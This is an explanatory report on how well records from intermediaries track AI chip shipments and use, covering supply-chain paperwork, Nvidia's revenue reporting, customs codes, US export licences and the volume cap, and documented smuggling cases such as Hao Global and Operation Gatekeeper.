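# How reliable are reports of AI chip shipments and computing use that pass through intermediaries?

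## The route from chip maker to user, and the records made along it

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best-known examples are the H100 and the newer B200 from Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and has other companies make them. Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the user. One firm builds the chip into a server, a distributor and perhaps a few resellers pass the server on, a data-centre operator houses it, and a cloud provider rents it out by the hour. These companies are intermediaries, and most of what a government can learn about the chips comes from them.

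An official who has to oversee AI through its hardware needs to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who controls them, and who uses them. No company on the route has all of this information. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and whom it billed, while a cloud provider knows who pays for the machines in its own data centers. The official has to combine this information, and some of the firms that hold it would lose business by reporting it honestly.

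### Why anyone counts chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the usual case for governing AI through computing power. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can prevent someone from getting them, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. Computing power can also be measured, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in producing it. An early essay in the magazine Asterisk suggested that a registry could record each change of a chip's ownership, much as registries do for cars, because manufacturers already mark each advanced chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove.

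Sastry and colleagues also hold that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is reasonable for one chip on a test bench, but much less obvious for a hundred thousand chips that have each passed through four or five companies. The concentration they point to is at the top of the supply chain, and further down there are a great many buyers.

Computing power is only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can produce the same capability with fewer chips, and some narrow models could be dangerous even though they need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that controls give people a reason to evade them. A chip count also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model, running an existing one for customers, or sitting in crates. Officials can use a large count to decide where to look first.

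### One batch, from wafer to rented hour

The table follows a hypothetical batch of 800 B200s along a fairly long route, in which they end up in 100 servers with eight chips each. Contracts differ, so the entries on title (legal ownership) describe the common arrangement.

| Stage | Who holds title | Who holds the goods | Record made | What the next party never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging | Foundry, then Nvidia | Foundry or packaging firm | Wafer lots, yields, delivery notes | How many chips failed, and who got the rest |
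| Final assembly and test | Usually Nvidia | Contract manufacturer | Serial numbers, test logs | The full production list |
| Server maker | Server maker | Server maker | Nvidia's invoice; list matching chips to servers | Usually that list |
| Distributor | Distributor | Warehouse or freight forwarder | Invoice, packing list, customs entry | The server maker's terms and other buyers |
| Reseller | Reseller, perhaps for a day | Often still the forwarder | Invoice, end-user statement | Earlier sales and their prices |
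| Data centre | Cloud provider or a leasing company | Data-centre operator | Delivery receipt, asset register | Serial numbers and purchase history |
| Cloud customer | No change | No change | Rental contract, bills, access logs | The renter's own dealings, if it sells the time on |

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the companies at the top of this table. TSMC and Samsung make the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package the products. Records at this stage should be good, since few parties are involved and each bills by quantity, but they measure different things. Wafer records cover discs, packaging records cover the pieces that remain after cutting and bonding, and assembly records cover finished modules. Because some pieces fail along the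 way, the number of wafers gives only an upper limit on the number of chips.

Nvidia records the batch in its accounts when it sells the chips to the server maker, because it books revenue when control of the product passes to its customer. The chips can change owner with little or no movement, since Hon Hai builds and sells servers as well as working for Nvidia as a contractor. The server maker also creates a list that matches each chip's serial number to a server's serial number. This list is probably the most useful document on the route, but it normally stays in the server maker's files. From here on, the paperwork describes servers, and a buyer further along the route may receive only a model name and a quantity.

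When a distributor ships the 100 servers abroad, the customs entry lists a product code, a weight and a value, but it may not list the number of chips inside. The reseller who buys the servers next may never handle them, since a freight forwarder can hold them while ownership passes from one company to another on paper. Around this point, a seller asks for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. The statement is an obvious place to lie because it comes from the buyer and the sellers further up the chain mostly take it on trust.

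By the time the servers reach a cloud provider, four sellers have each issued an invoice for the same batch. An analyst who added up those invoices without using serial numbers to identify duplicates would count 3,200 chips instead of 800.

The last step, renting out the servers, produces the fewest records. Neither ownership nor the hardware moves, so nothing passes through customs, though the customer may be on another continent. The remaining records are a contract naming whoever pays and the cloud provider's logs of which account connected, when, and from which network address. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), advises operators to consider such logging because investigators may later need it. Even a full log identifies only the account, so if a customer resells its rented time, the log doesn't show who that customer's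 users are.

Warranty claims can send information from the user back to the chip maker. Nvidia gives end users a limited warranty of one to three years, so it may receive a broken chip's serial number from a site to which it never sold anything. This happens only when a chip breaks and the owner is willing to make a claim.

### What a seller has to ask

The usual legal remedy for these gaps is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking, which requires a seller to identify a customer, its owners and its intended use before supplying it. The seller confirms from official documents that the company exists, traces its ownership up to the ultimate parent company, compares the names with government lists of restricted parties, and asks what the goods are for. It must then judge whether the answer is plausible, since a firm with no data centre and no history in computing, for example,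 has little use for 100 AI servers.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made such procedures a condition of licences to sell certain older AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers people who only rent the chips, because licence conditions restrict remote access for users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or one of several other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

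A KYC check covers only the seller's direct customer. The distributor in the example can know the reseller thoroughly and still have only the reseller's word about the next buyer. If every seller checks its customer honestly, the whole chain is sound, but one careless or complicit seller is enough to break it, and the official sees none of the checks.

### Short chains and long chains

How much this matters depends on how many chips pass through several intermediaries. The largest cloud companies buy from Nvidia directly or through a server maker that builds to their order, then run the machines themselves. An official who wants to know where those chips are can ask one company, which owns them and keeps an inventory. To trace a chip that passes through a distributor and two resellers to a small cloud provider, the official would need records from at least four companies, perhaps in four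 countries.

Nvidia publishes a breakdown of its sales by type of customer, but not by route. Nvidia (2026) introduced two customer groups in its May 2026 results. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the biggest consumer internet companies, and the second group covers specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data-centre products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of this (about 56%) came from the hyperscale group and $47.5 billion (about 44%) from the other.

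As a rough estimate, somewhat over half of Nvidia's data-centre sales by value go to large companies through a short chain, and somewhat under half go to buyers who might be supplied through a longer one. The share that goes through resellers could be a good deal lower than the second figure. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, the note in its annual accounts that breaks down revenue, lists cloud companies and AI model makers as both direct and indirect customers, but lists "Neocloud builders", the newer specialised AI clouds, only as indirect ones.

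The hyperscale figure has the opposite weakness, because even a short chain often includes an intermediary. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. In the October quarter, three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of all revenue. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) notes that a direct buyer may be a server builder with several clients, so these are not the shares of the three largest operators.

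### Units

Chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. US export law measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the numbers it uses. Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP the same when a chip doubles its speed by using numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,980 × 8). A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of about 36,000.

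Analysts outside government more often use the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Measured by TPP, one B200 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents (36,000 ÷ 15,800). An order for 100 H100s and 50 B200s would be counted as follows.

| | Chips | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 100 | 1,580,000 | 100 |
| 50 B200s | 50 | 1,800,000 | 114 |
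| Whole order | 150 | 3,380,000 | 214 |

The B200s are a third of the chips but provide more than half of the computing power. The record should include the model names, the number of chips (150), and their total computing power (214 H100-equivalents). Readers can't work out the computing power from the chip count alone, and inspectors can't work out how many chips to look for from the H100-equivalents alone.

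Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zero and is twice the ordinary figure. Total processing performance (TPP) uses the ordinary figure, so anyone who calculates it from the sparse speed will get double the correct result. A chip's usefulness also depends on more than its peak arithmetic speed. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has only about 15% of the H100's TPP but moves data in and out of memory faster. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it, and for any chip that matches its memory or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data). A total in H100-equivalents therefore depends on how other chips are converted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents,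 which is a measure of computing power and not a count of physical chips.

### Four ways to lose information

Omission means that no record reaches the overseer, often without anyone breaking a rule. If a company sells used servers to another buyer in the same country, customs makes no record because the goods cross no border. Nvidia acknowledges that buyers may resell its products online or on an unauthorised "gray market", and says this is one reason it finds demand hard to forecast.

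Delay means that the record is true but out of date. Nvidia counts a chip as sold once the server maker has control of it, and the chip may then wait for a rack, a power connection or a buyer. Nvidia says its hyperscale partners took about a month to bring its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production, twice as fast as with the previous generation. Smaller buyers may well take longer. When sales are growing fast, even a short lag leaves installations well below sales. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion in the next. If every system took exactly one quarter to install, installations in the later quarter would be 17% below sales even if nobody concealed any chips.

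Aggregation means that someone has added up true details and passed on only the sum. The $47.5 billion above combines three kinds of customer, which can't be separated using the published figure alone. Aggregation can greatly distort public statistics, but it is the easiest of the four to repair because whoever calculated the sum normally still has the details, and a regulator can ask for them.

A false statement is an entry in a record that its maker knows to be untrue. In December 2025, US prosecutors described an example in Operation Gatekeeper, a case about the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the allegations, people at several US warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and classified the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor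 controllers". A search of export records for AI chips would have missed these goods. In another case, an indictment alleges that four people bought chips through a Florida front company, Janford Realtor, and created fake contracts to make it look as if the end users were in Malaysia and Thailand.

These losses can look the same in the reports. Suppose a distributor reports sending 800 chips to a country and the data centres there report 700. The missing 100 may be in a warehouse, in a neighbour's server room, counted in another company's total, or in a third country under a false label.

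### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Some inaccuracy in individual reports does little harm to a total, because random errors partly offset one another. Suppose 400 resellers each report sales of about 100 chips, and each miscounts by about five, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is s × √n, where s is the typical error of one report and n is the number of reports. Here that is 5 × √400, or 100 chips, which is 0.25% of the 40,000 total. The percentage shrinks further with more reports.

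If 40 of the 400 resellers each deliberately leave out 20 chips, the errors all go in the same direction, and 800 chips go unreported. That is 2% of the total and eight times the random error. Collecting twice as many reports would not shrink this 2% gap if the share of dishonest resellers stayed the same. The missing chips are also unlikely to be a random sample, because somebody wanted them hidden, and they are the ones an overseer most wants to find.

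Honest mistakes can have the same effect if many people make the same one. If a form doesn't specify whether to report a chip's sparse or ordinary speed, hundreds of careful answers can be wrong in the same direction. In a growing market, reporting delays always make the number of installed chips look too small.

A false declaration can also leave the worldwide total correct. If a seller declares that our 800 B200s went to one country but ships them to another, the first country's count is 800 too high and the second's is 800 too low. An analyst who checks only that global sales match global production will not notice the error. To find it, the analyst needs to compare the seller's record with a record of the same servers from someone other than the seller, such as the customs office or the data centre at the declared destination. Auditors call this reconciliation, and it works only if both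 records identify the goods precisely enough to match them.

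## Counting shipments from company accounts, customs data and licences

There is no public count of the AI chips shipped to each country. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of chips it sells. Customs offices publish the value and weight of goods only in broad categories, and BIS keeps most of its licence files confidential. Analysts can still make a rough count by taking the worldwide total from company accounts, using customs data to divide it among countries, and checking the result against licences where the US government restricts sales.

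### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes much more than chip sales. It was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026, of which Nvidia attributes $31.4 billion to networking equipment and $162.4 billion to computing products. The computing revenue represents about 5.4 million chips if each brought in $30,000 on average, or about 4.1 million at $40,000. Both prices are assumptions, because Nvidia sells chips singly and inside complete systems and publishes no average. The worldwide total is therefore uncertain by a quarter or more, in addition to any uncertainty about where the chips went.

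The categories also change. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) divides data-centre revenue by type of customer and has no line for networking in that table. That quarter, it moved one company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed, and it restated the earlier figures to match. Revenue also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. An analyst who starts from factory output would have to subtract the $6.9 billion of finished goods that Nvidia held at the end of the quarter.

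### Billing address, shipping address, headquarters

A sale can be billed in one country, shipped to another and made to a customer with headquarters in a third. Until the middle of 2025, Nvidia divided its revenue by country using the customer's billing address. Since the quarter ending in October 2025 it has used the customer's headquarters, which it says gives a better picture. It has also restated earlier periods, so the breakdown for the quarter to 27 July 2025 is available by both methods.

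| Revenue, $ million | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23,470 | 32,897 |
| Singapore | 10,156 | No separate line |
| Taiwan | 8,529 | 8,902 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2,769 | 3,985 |
| Other | 1,819 | 959 |
| Total | 46,743 | 46,743 |

Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market by billing address, with 22% of revenue, but the newer version does not list it separately. Nvidia explained in the original filing that customers use Singapore to centralise invoices and that the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". It added that US-based customers ordered more than 99% of the export-controlled computing products billed there. This is consistent with the $9.4 billion increase in the US figure under the new method.

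The data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) reports that Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of revenue by billing address in the year to January 2025, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. Someone who mistook the billing figure for deliveries would have overstated Singapore's share at least ninefold, and might well have concluded that tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips had gone missing there.

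By contrast, the change of method raised China's figure. Nvidia's revenue from China for the same year was $17.1 billion by billing address and $25.0 billion by headquarters, so companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong must have received at least $7.9 billion of invoices at addresses elsewhere. This may all be lawful, and it doesn't show where the goods went. But it is useful to officials who want to know who controls the chips, and it wasn't visible in the older tables.

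Joining the two series without accounting for the change creates false trends. US revenue appears to grow by 156%, from $23.5 billion to $60.1 billion, between the July 2025 quarter as first published and the July 2026 quarter. With both quarters on the headquarters basis, it grew by 83%.

Neither version shows where the chips are now. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan supplied 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter, up from 19% a year earlier, and many of them are server makers that ship abroad. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers is for the United States and Europe. The other 24% has no published destination and could be as much as $10 billion for the year to January 2026.

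The revenue figure for China is just as hard to interpret. It was $7.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, yet according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia's November forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. The two figures needn't conflict, because the $7.9 billion covers every product, including gaming cards, and may include sales to Chinese-owned companies that take delivery in other countries. The accounts don't break the total down by product or place of delivery.

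### Tariff codes

Customs data records goods crossing a border, so it can show the destinations that company accounts leave out. Almost every country classifies goods under the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes. A loose AI chip normally falls under 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers. A circuit board with chips mounted on it usually falls under 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories, although importers declare some boards under 8471.80, a residual category for computer units. A finished server normally falls under 8471.50, which covers processing units.

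None of these codes isolates AI chips. Code 8542.31 also covers washing machine processors, 8473.30 covers memory modules and computer cases, and 8471.50 covers the ordinary servers that run company websites. Countries can add their own digits to make narrower categories, but they don't all add the same ones, so a narrow category in American statistics may have no Malaysian counterpart.

Price and weight can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms and might cost $300,000, or about $2,300 a kilogram. An ordinary server that weighs 25 kilograms and costs $10,000 works out to $400 a kilogram. If the average value per kilogram under customs code 8471.50 rises sharply on one route, AI servers are a likely reason. The method works best on records of single shipments, since a monthly total mixes the two kinds of server.

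The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* reports that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of "AI chips and other processors" from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. To convert a figure like this into a number of chips, an analyst has to guess both AI chips' share of the total and their price. A 60% share at $40,000 per chip gives 51,000 chips, while a 90% share at $30,000 gives 102,000.

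The increase is better evidence than the level. The total for two months exceeded the total for the previous twelve, so the average monthly rate rose more than sixfold, and ordinary processors are unlikely to account for that.

### One server, three borders

Customs data counts border crossings, and AI hardware often crosses several borders before it reaches a data centre. Suppose a firm in Taiwan packages eight B200 chips and sends them to Thailand, where a factory mounts them on a board. The factory sends the board to Mexico, where a server maker builds it into a server and ships the server to the United States. The values in this example are invented, but the codes are the usual ones.

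| Crossing | What crosses | Code | Declared value | Chips inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Thailand | Eight loose chips | 8542.31 | $240,000 | 8 |
| Thailand to Mexico | One board | 8473.30 | $260,000 | 8 |
| Mexico to United States | One server | 8471.50 | $350,000 | 8 |
| Sum of the entries | | | $850,000 | 24 |

An analyst who adds up the three export records counts 24 chips and $850,000 of trade, although only eight chips exist. Each border crossing also produces an import record, so an analyst who adds imports and exports together counts 48 chips.

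The correction is to work out how many chips stay in each country:

chips that stay = chips made there + chips imported − chips exported

Taiwan makes eight chips and exports all eight. Thailand and Mexico each import eight and export eight, so none of these three countries has any left. The United States imports eight and exports none, so it has eight, which is the correct world total.

The subtraction has to be done in chips rather than dollars, because assembly adds value at every step. In dollars, Thailand would show a surplus of $20,000 and Mexico one of $90,000, as if each had produced AI chips. Customs entries can omit the chip count, in which case the analyst must infer it from the model name or price. Where that isn't possible, a cruder method is to count only finished servers that enter countries with no server factories. This avoids most of the triple counting but misses chips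 that arrive without being installed in servers.

Timing adds to the error. If the Thai factory receives eight chips in March and ships the boards in May, the April figures show eight chips in Thailand. The chips are there, but a table of chips by country would count them as computing capacity when they are still a factory's work in progress.

### Why two countries report different totals

The $3.4 billion figure for Malaysia's imports comes from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, so it measures Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. Malaysia's own figure would almost certainly differ, even if every trader had been honest.

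Export and import records of the same shipment can differ partly because exporting countries usually record the price at the port of departure, while most importing countries add freight and insurance. Goods that leave in late April may arrive in May, so the two countries may count them in different months. The two customs offices may also choose different codes for the same board, particularly when one regards it as a part and the other as a complete unit.

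The largest differences tend to come from goods that pass through a third country. Exporters usually name the last destination they know of, while importers usually record the country where the goods were made. Suppose a Taiwanese firm sells $100 million of servers made in Taiwan to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them on to Malaysia. Taiwan records a $100 million export to Singapore, and Malaysia records an import from Taiwan of perhaps $103 million, including freight. Singapore may record an import and a re-export, or leave both out of its main statistics if the goods only changed ships there. Taiwan's data then show no matching export to Malaysia, and Singapore's may show no matching import from Taiwan.

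A gap between the two countries' totals is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself. It suggests diversion more strongly if it keeps growing in one direction, for one customs code, after adjusting for freight and transit. Even then, the next step is to look at individual shipments, because the totals can't show which ones were diverted.

### What a licence record adds

Licence applications are much more precise than tariff codes because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand the details it wants. Under its *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, anyone who applies to export controlled AI chips, or servers that contain them, must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which may be conditional on the licence being approved. BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity on the order, which makes it harder to get a licence for a large quantity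 before finding buyers.

The applicant must also state the total TPP of each item, which is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in it. An H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed, has a TPP of about 15,800. An application for 100 servers with eight H200s each should state a total of about 12.6 million (800 × 15,800). If the stated total is half or double that, the applicant has miscounted the chips, used the wrong speed or described a different product.

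Even a detailed licence records only permission to ship. In August 2025 the US government granted licences to ship some H20s to China, but at the end of that month Nvidia reported that it had shipped nothing under them. By its November filing, according to a summary of Nvidia (2025), it had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales. An analyst who treated the licensed quantity as delivered would have counted chips as being in China when they were still in a warehouse or had not been built.

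The buyer's government can also stop a licensed sale. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips selectively and sometimes requires companies to buy Chinese chips alongside them. The electronic declaration that an exporter files with US customs for each shipment is a better record of delivery than the licence. Each declaration carries the licence number, so officials can add up the declarations under a licence and compare the total with the permitted quantity.

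Licence records also leave out every sale that doesn't need a licence. In the July 2025 quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that faced no restriction. A count based on licences for sales to China would have missed those chips, and a count that assumed every H20 was in China would have put them in the wrong country.

### A cap that depends on the count

The January 2026 rule that requires KYC checks for chip sales to China also sets a limit that nobody can enforce without a reliable count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse to license exports to China of the H200 and similar chips, meaning those with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS now decides case by case, provided that the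 applicant meets several conditions. One is a volume cap, which in symbols is

C ≤ 0.5 × U

where C is the total TPP of the model exported to China and Macau, and U is the total TPP of the same model shipped to US customers for use in the United States, from its launch to the date of the application. All chips of one model have the same TPP, so the limit comes to one chip for China for every two that stay in the United States.

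Officials should be able to measure C fairly well, at least for legal exports. The easier treatment covers only shipments that leave from the United States. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes it will refuse exports from other countries. Tang and Tran explain that chips made in Taiwan must first pass through a US testing laboratory, and that this route also lets the United States collect a 25% tariff on them. Every licensed chip should therefore appear in a US export declaration.

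U is much harder to check, because a sale between two American companies creates no customs record. The applicant supplies the figure, and Nvidia's published accounts can't confirm it. They combine all products and assign revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, but an American cloud company may install its chips in Norway or Japan. Import statistics have also become less useful, because H200s bound for China now enter the United States first. Counting them as American supply makes U too large.

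A modest error in U can greatly change the ratio of Chinese to American chips. Suppose a supplier reports shipping one million H200s for use in the United States, which permits 500,000 for China, and exports exactly that number. If smugglers have taken 100,000 of the chips reported as American to China, the United States has 900,000 and China has 600,000. China then has 67% of the American quantity, although the paperwork shows 50%. Because the smuggled chips are still counted as American, they also raise the legal limit for further exports.

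The rule's wording also creates difficulties. U includes every chip shipped since launch, even those that American companies have since retired, and Tang and Tran note that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s. The rule does not specify whose exports count towards C. The natural reading is that everyone's do, but a server maker applying for a licence knows only its own exports.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", without naming any. The laboratory tests whether the chips perform as described, and can use a sample, but it does not check the count. BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. This formal estimate of the burden on applicants is weak evidence of how closely officials will check, but 17 minutes is a short time to document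 every American shipment of a chip since its launch.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under one million H200s. If that estimate is based on the cap, it implies that suppliers had shipped nearly two million for use in the United States. Actual sales may be far below the limit, since Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its November forecast.

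### What C4ADS found in public records

Researchers outside government can't see licence files or Nvidia's customer list, but they can search public records for signs of chips that shouldn't be in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, did this in *Covert Compute*, using Chinese procurement documents, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers.

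The procurement documents showed Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. For example, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip that the United States has restricted since October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University published a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, but had not yet awarded it. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, so a search of contract titles would have missed them.

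These documents are good evidence of who wanted the chips and who promised to supply them, but weaker evidence of a recent breach of export controls. A tender or contract doesn't prove delivery or show when the chip entered China. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market and sold it there legally until the United States tightened its rules in late 2023, so a reseller could still be offering old stock.

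C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. These records are more direct evidence of diversion because they show the goods leaving for a restricted destination. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier investigation by another open-source research group, also used export data and found routes through two of the same countries. This gives the pattern some support, though the two groups may have relied on overlapping records.

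Neither search can produce a total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because the procurement records cover about six months and it counted only chips named in the documents. The purchases and shipments together come to about $15 million, less than a tenth of the $160 million in the Operation Gatekeeper case alone. A search for Nvidia product names would not have found the chips in that case, which allegedly travelled under false labels. Analysts can't scale the result up either, because nobody knows what share of smugglers describe their goods accurately. Searching more documents doesn't solve that problem, even at the scale of C4ADS's earlier search for the New York Times, which covered more than 100,000 procurement documents.

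Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the 50 diverted shipments. Bloomberg and the New York Times have described it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS used company registers to trace Megaspeed's network of owners, who may have ties to China. Neither the import figure nor the registers show who used the chips after they arrived.

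## Identifying the end user when a reseller stands in between

Import records and company registers seldom name the party that ends up with the chips, so someone has to ask, and in practice the seller does. Because the chips go from Nvidia through a server maker and a reseller before they reach the user, the buyer has to tell the reseller who the user is, and the reseller has to tell the server maker.

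### What a seller can check

Suppose a small company asks a distributor for 100 AI servers. The distributor starts its know-your-customer (KYC) check by looking up names on government lists of restricted parties, such as BIS's Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. These lists are reliable, but the distributor can only look up the names it has, and a company registered last month won't be on any list. Morrison Foerster describe a California company, ALX Solutions, that was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips its operators allegedly later smuggled.

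The next step, tracing ownership, is less reliable. A register shows who legally owns a company's shares, but the legal owner may not control the company. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, belongs on paper to one individual. The Wire China, a news magazine, found two clues outside the register that connect it to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. Someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and a supplier had described the company in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary.

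The distributor can verify that a person signed the end-user statement and perhaps that the person works for the company. Everything else in the statement is an assertion, including the final recipient, the address, the purpose and any promise not to pass the goods on. A reseller who signs one is describing somebody else's plans. Lying in such a statement can be a crime, which probably deters people who live and own property in the United States more than it deters the owner of a shell company abroad.

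Finally, the distributor looks for warning signs. BIS published a list of them for AI chips in May 2025. Morrison Foerster draws on that list and recent cases for its own, whose signs include customers with no business history or technical ability to use the chips, unclear ownership, and routes through common transshipment hubs. Another sign is a mismatch between the companies that buy, receive and pay for the goods. According to the complaint in the ALX case, freight forwarders were named as the final recipients, and payments came from a Chinese company not listed as a recipient.

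BIS also lists data centres that lack the electricity, cooling or floor space for the servers they are supposed to hold. This is probably the best of these tests, because a seller can get the facts from a landlord or power company instead of the buyer. One hundred servers with eight B200s each need about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, so a buyer whose lease provides 200 kilowatts would need to explain the shortfall. But enough power only shows that the servers could run at the site, and they may still go somewhere else.

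Most warning signs also appear among honest buyers, since many AI cloud companies are new and have little history. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 buyers intend to divert their chips, and a given sign appears in 80% of those 20 and 15% of the rest. The sign flags 16 diverters and 147 honest companies, so only about one flagged buyer in ten is a diverter. If a second, independent sign is equally common in each group, about 13 diverters and 22 honest companies show both, so 37% of the buyers with both signs are diverters. A seller may therefore reasonably treat one sign as a reason to ask more questions, and two or three together as much stronger evidence of diversion.

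### Hao Global

The best-documented failure of these checks is the purchase of Nvidia chips by Hao Global, a small Texas company. On 10 October 2025, the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Much of what follows therefore comes from a plea agreement. Two other men charged in the wider Operation Gatekeeper investigation pleaded not guilty, and the claims about their involvement are still allegations.

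Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports from court documents that Hsu agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000. That is 7,032 chips at an average of about $22,900 each. The seller was Lenovo, a server maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. According to The Wire China, the court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

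The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 boards for a total of $10.8 million. Each board holds up to eight chips, so the order included as many as 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

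Fortune Global was the customer behind Hao Global for a later order. It wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 boards with 2,400 chips, worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards. BIS agents detained the chips in Atlanta that February when Hsu tried to export them. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the detained boards had incorrect shipping information.

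The first two steps of a customer check would probably have revealed no problem, because Hao Global was a real company and its owner was an American citizen who lived in Texas. The lie concerned the next buyer, with whom Lenovo had no direct dealings. Checking for warning signs would have had a better chance of exposing it. Hao Global had been dormant since 2014 before it suddenly ordered thousands of AI chips. The business addresses that Hsu and his associates provided were vacant office suites, so a visit might have been enough to stop the sale.

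Lenovo couldn't see one of the strongest signs, which was that Hsu and his company, Hao Global, received money from China. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers, often sent by way of other countries. Lenovo saw only an American company paying for an American purchase. Hao Global's bank was better placed to notice the mismatch, though it might not have known what the money was for.

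There doesn't seem to be a published count of the chips that reached China. Click2Houston reports that investigators valued them at about $50 million and prevented the export of roughly another $100 million worth. At the average price of the whole order, $50 million would buy about 2,200 chips, or 31% of the 7,032. Only the first 480 or so have a published route to Hong Kong. Epoch AI lists the share of allegedly diverted chips that reached China as one of the main uncertainties in its smuggling estimate, and that share is only roughly known even in this case, which has a guilty plea.

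The dollar figures are also easy to confuse. The $160 million in the headlines covers both attempted and completed exports, so reading it as the value delivered to China would overstate deliveries about threefold. The $50 million figure appears in separate statements about the money that came from China, the chips that agents seized and the chips that got through.
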